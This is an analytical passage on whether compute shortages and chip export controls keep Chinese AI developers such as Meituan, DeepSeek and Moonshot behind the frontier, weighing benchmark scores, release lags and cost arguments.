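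The size of the run doesn't explain this result well. LongCat used about 2.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and came out 17 months later, but its independently measured GPQA score is only 6.5 points above R1's reported 71.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about the same compute as LongCat, and CAISI found it was only about eight months behind the frontier.

 

Meituan's data, post-training and experience probably matter more than the size of the run. Its chips could still have affected the model indirectly by making experiments slower or more expensive.

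### Is the ceiling decisive, or does it mainly raise costs?

Shortly before Kimi K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Epoch AI makes the milder claim that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage.

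This position explains why every model to lead the ECI since 2023 has been American. It explains the performance of individual models less well. Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored about the same with an estimated 1/86 of the training compute. Grok 4 may have been unusually inefficient, but if efficiency varies that much, training compute is a poor guide to the quality of any one model.

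Cunningham argues that export controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they design models more than whether they can build them. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. For customers with such tasks, a model several months behind may be good enough.

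The cost argument explains K3 well, but not why the gap has persisted. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. If extra spending could fully replace better chips, DeepSeek would also have had less reason to return to Nvidia after failing to train R2 on Ascends.

The evidence best supports the view that compute strongly affects who leads and how quickly others follow, but that followers can still match older models. If so, losing Nvidia chips would mainly delay followers. Moonshot has warned that losing overseas computing could stretch its release cycle from six months to more than a year. Its best model just before each new release would then be at least six months older than under the present schedule. At the frontier's recent pace, that would add about 7 ECI points to its lag.
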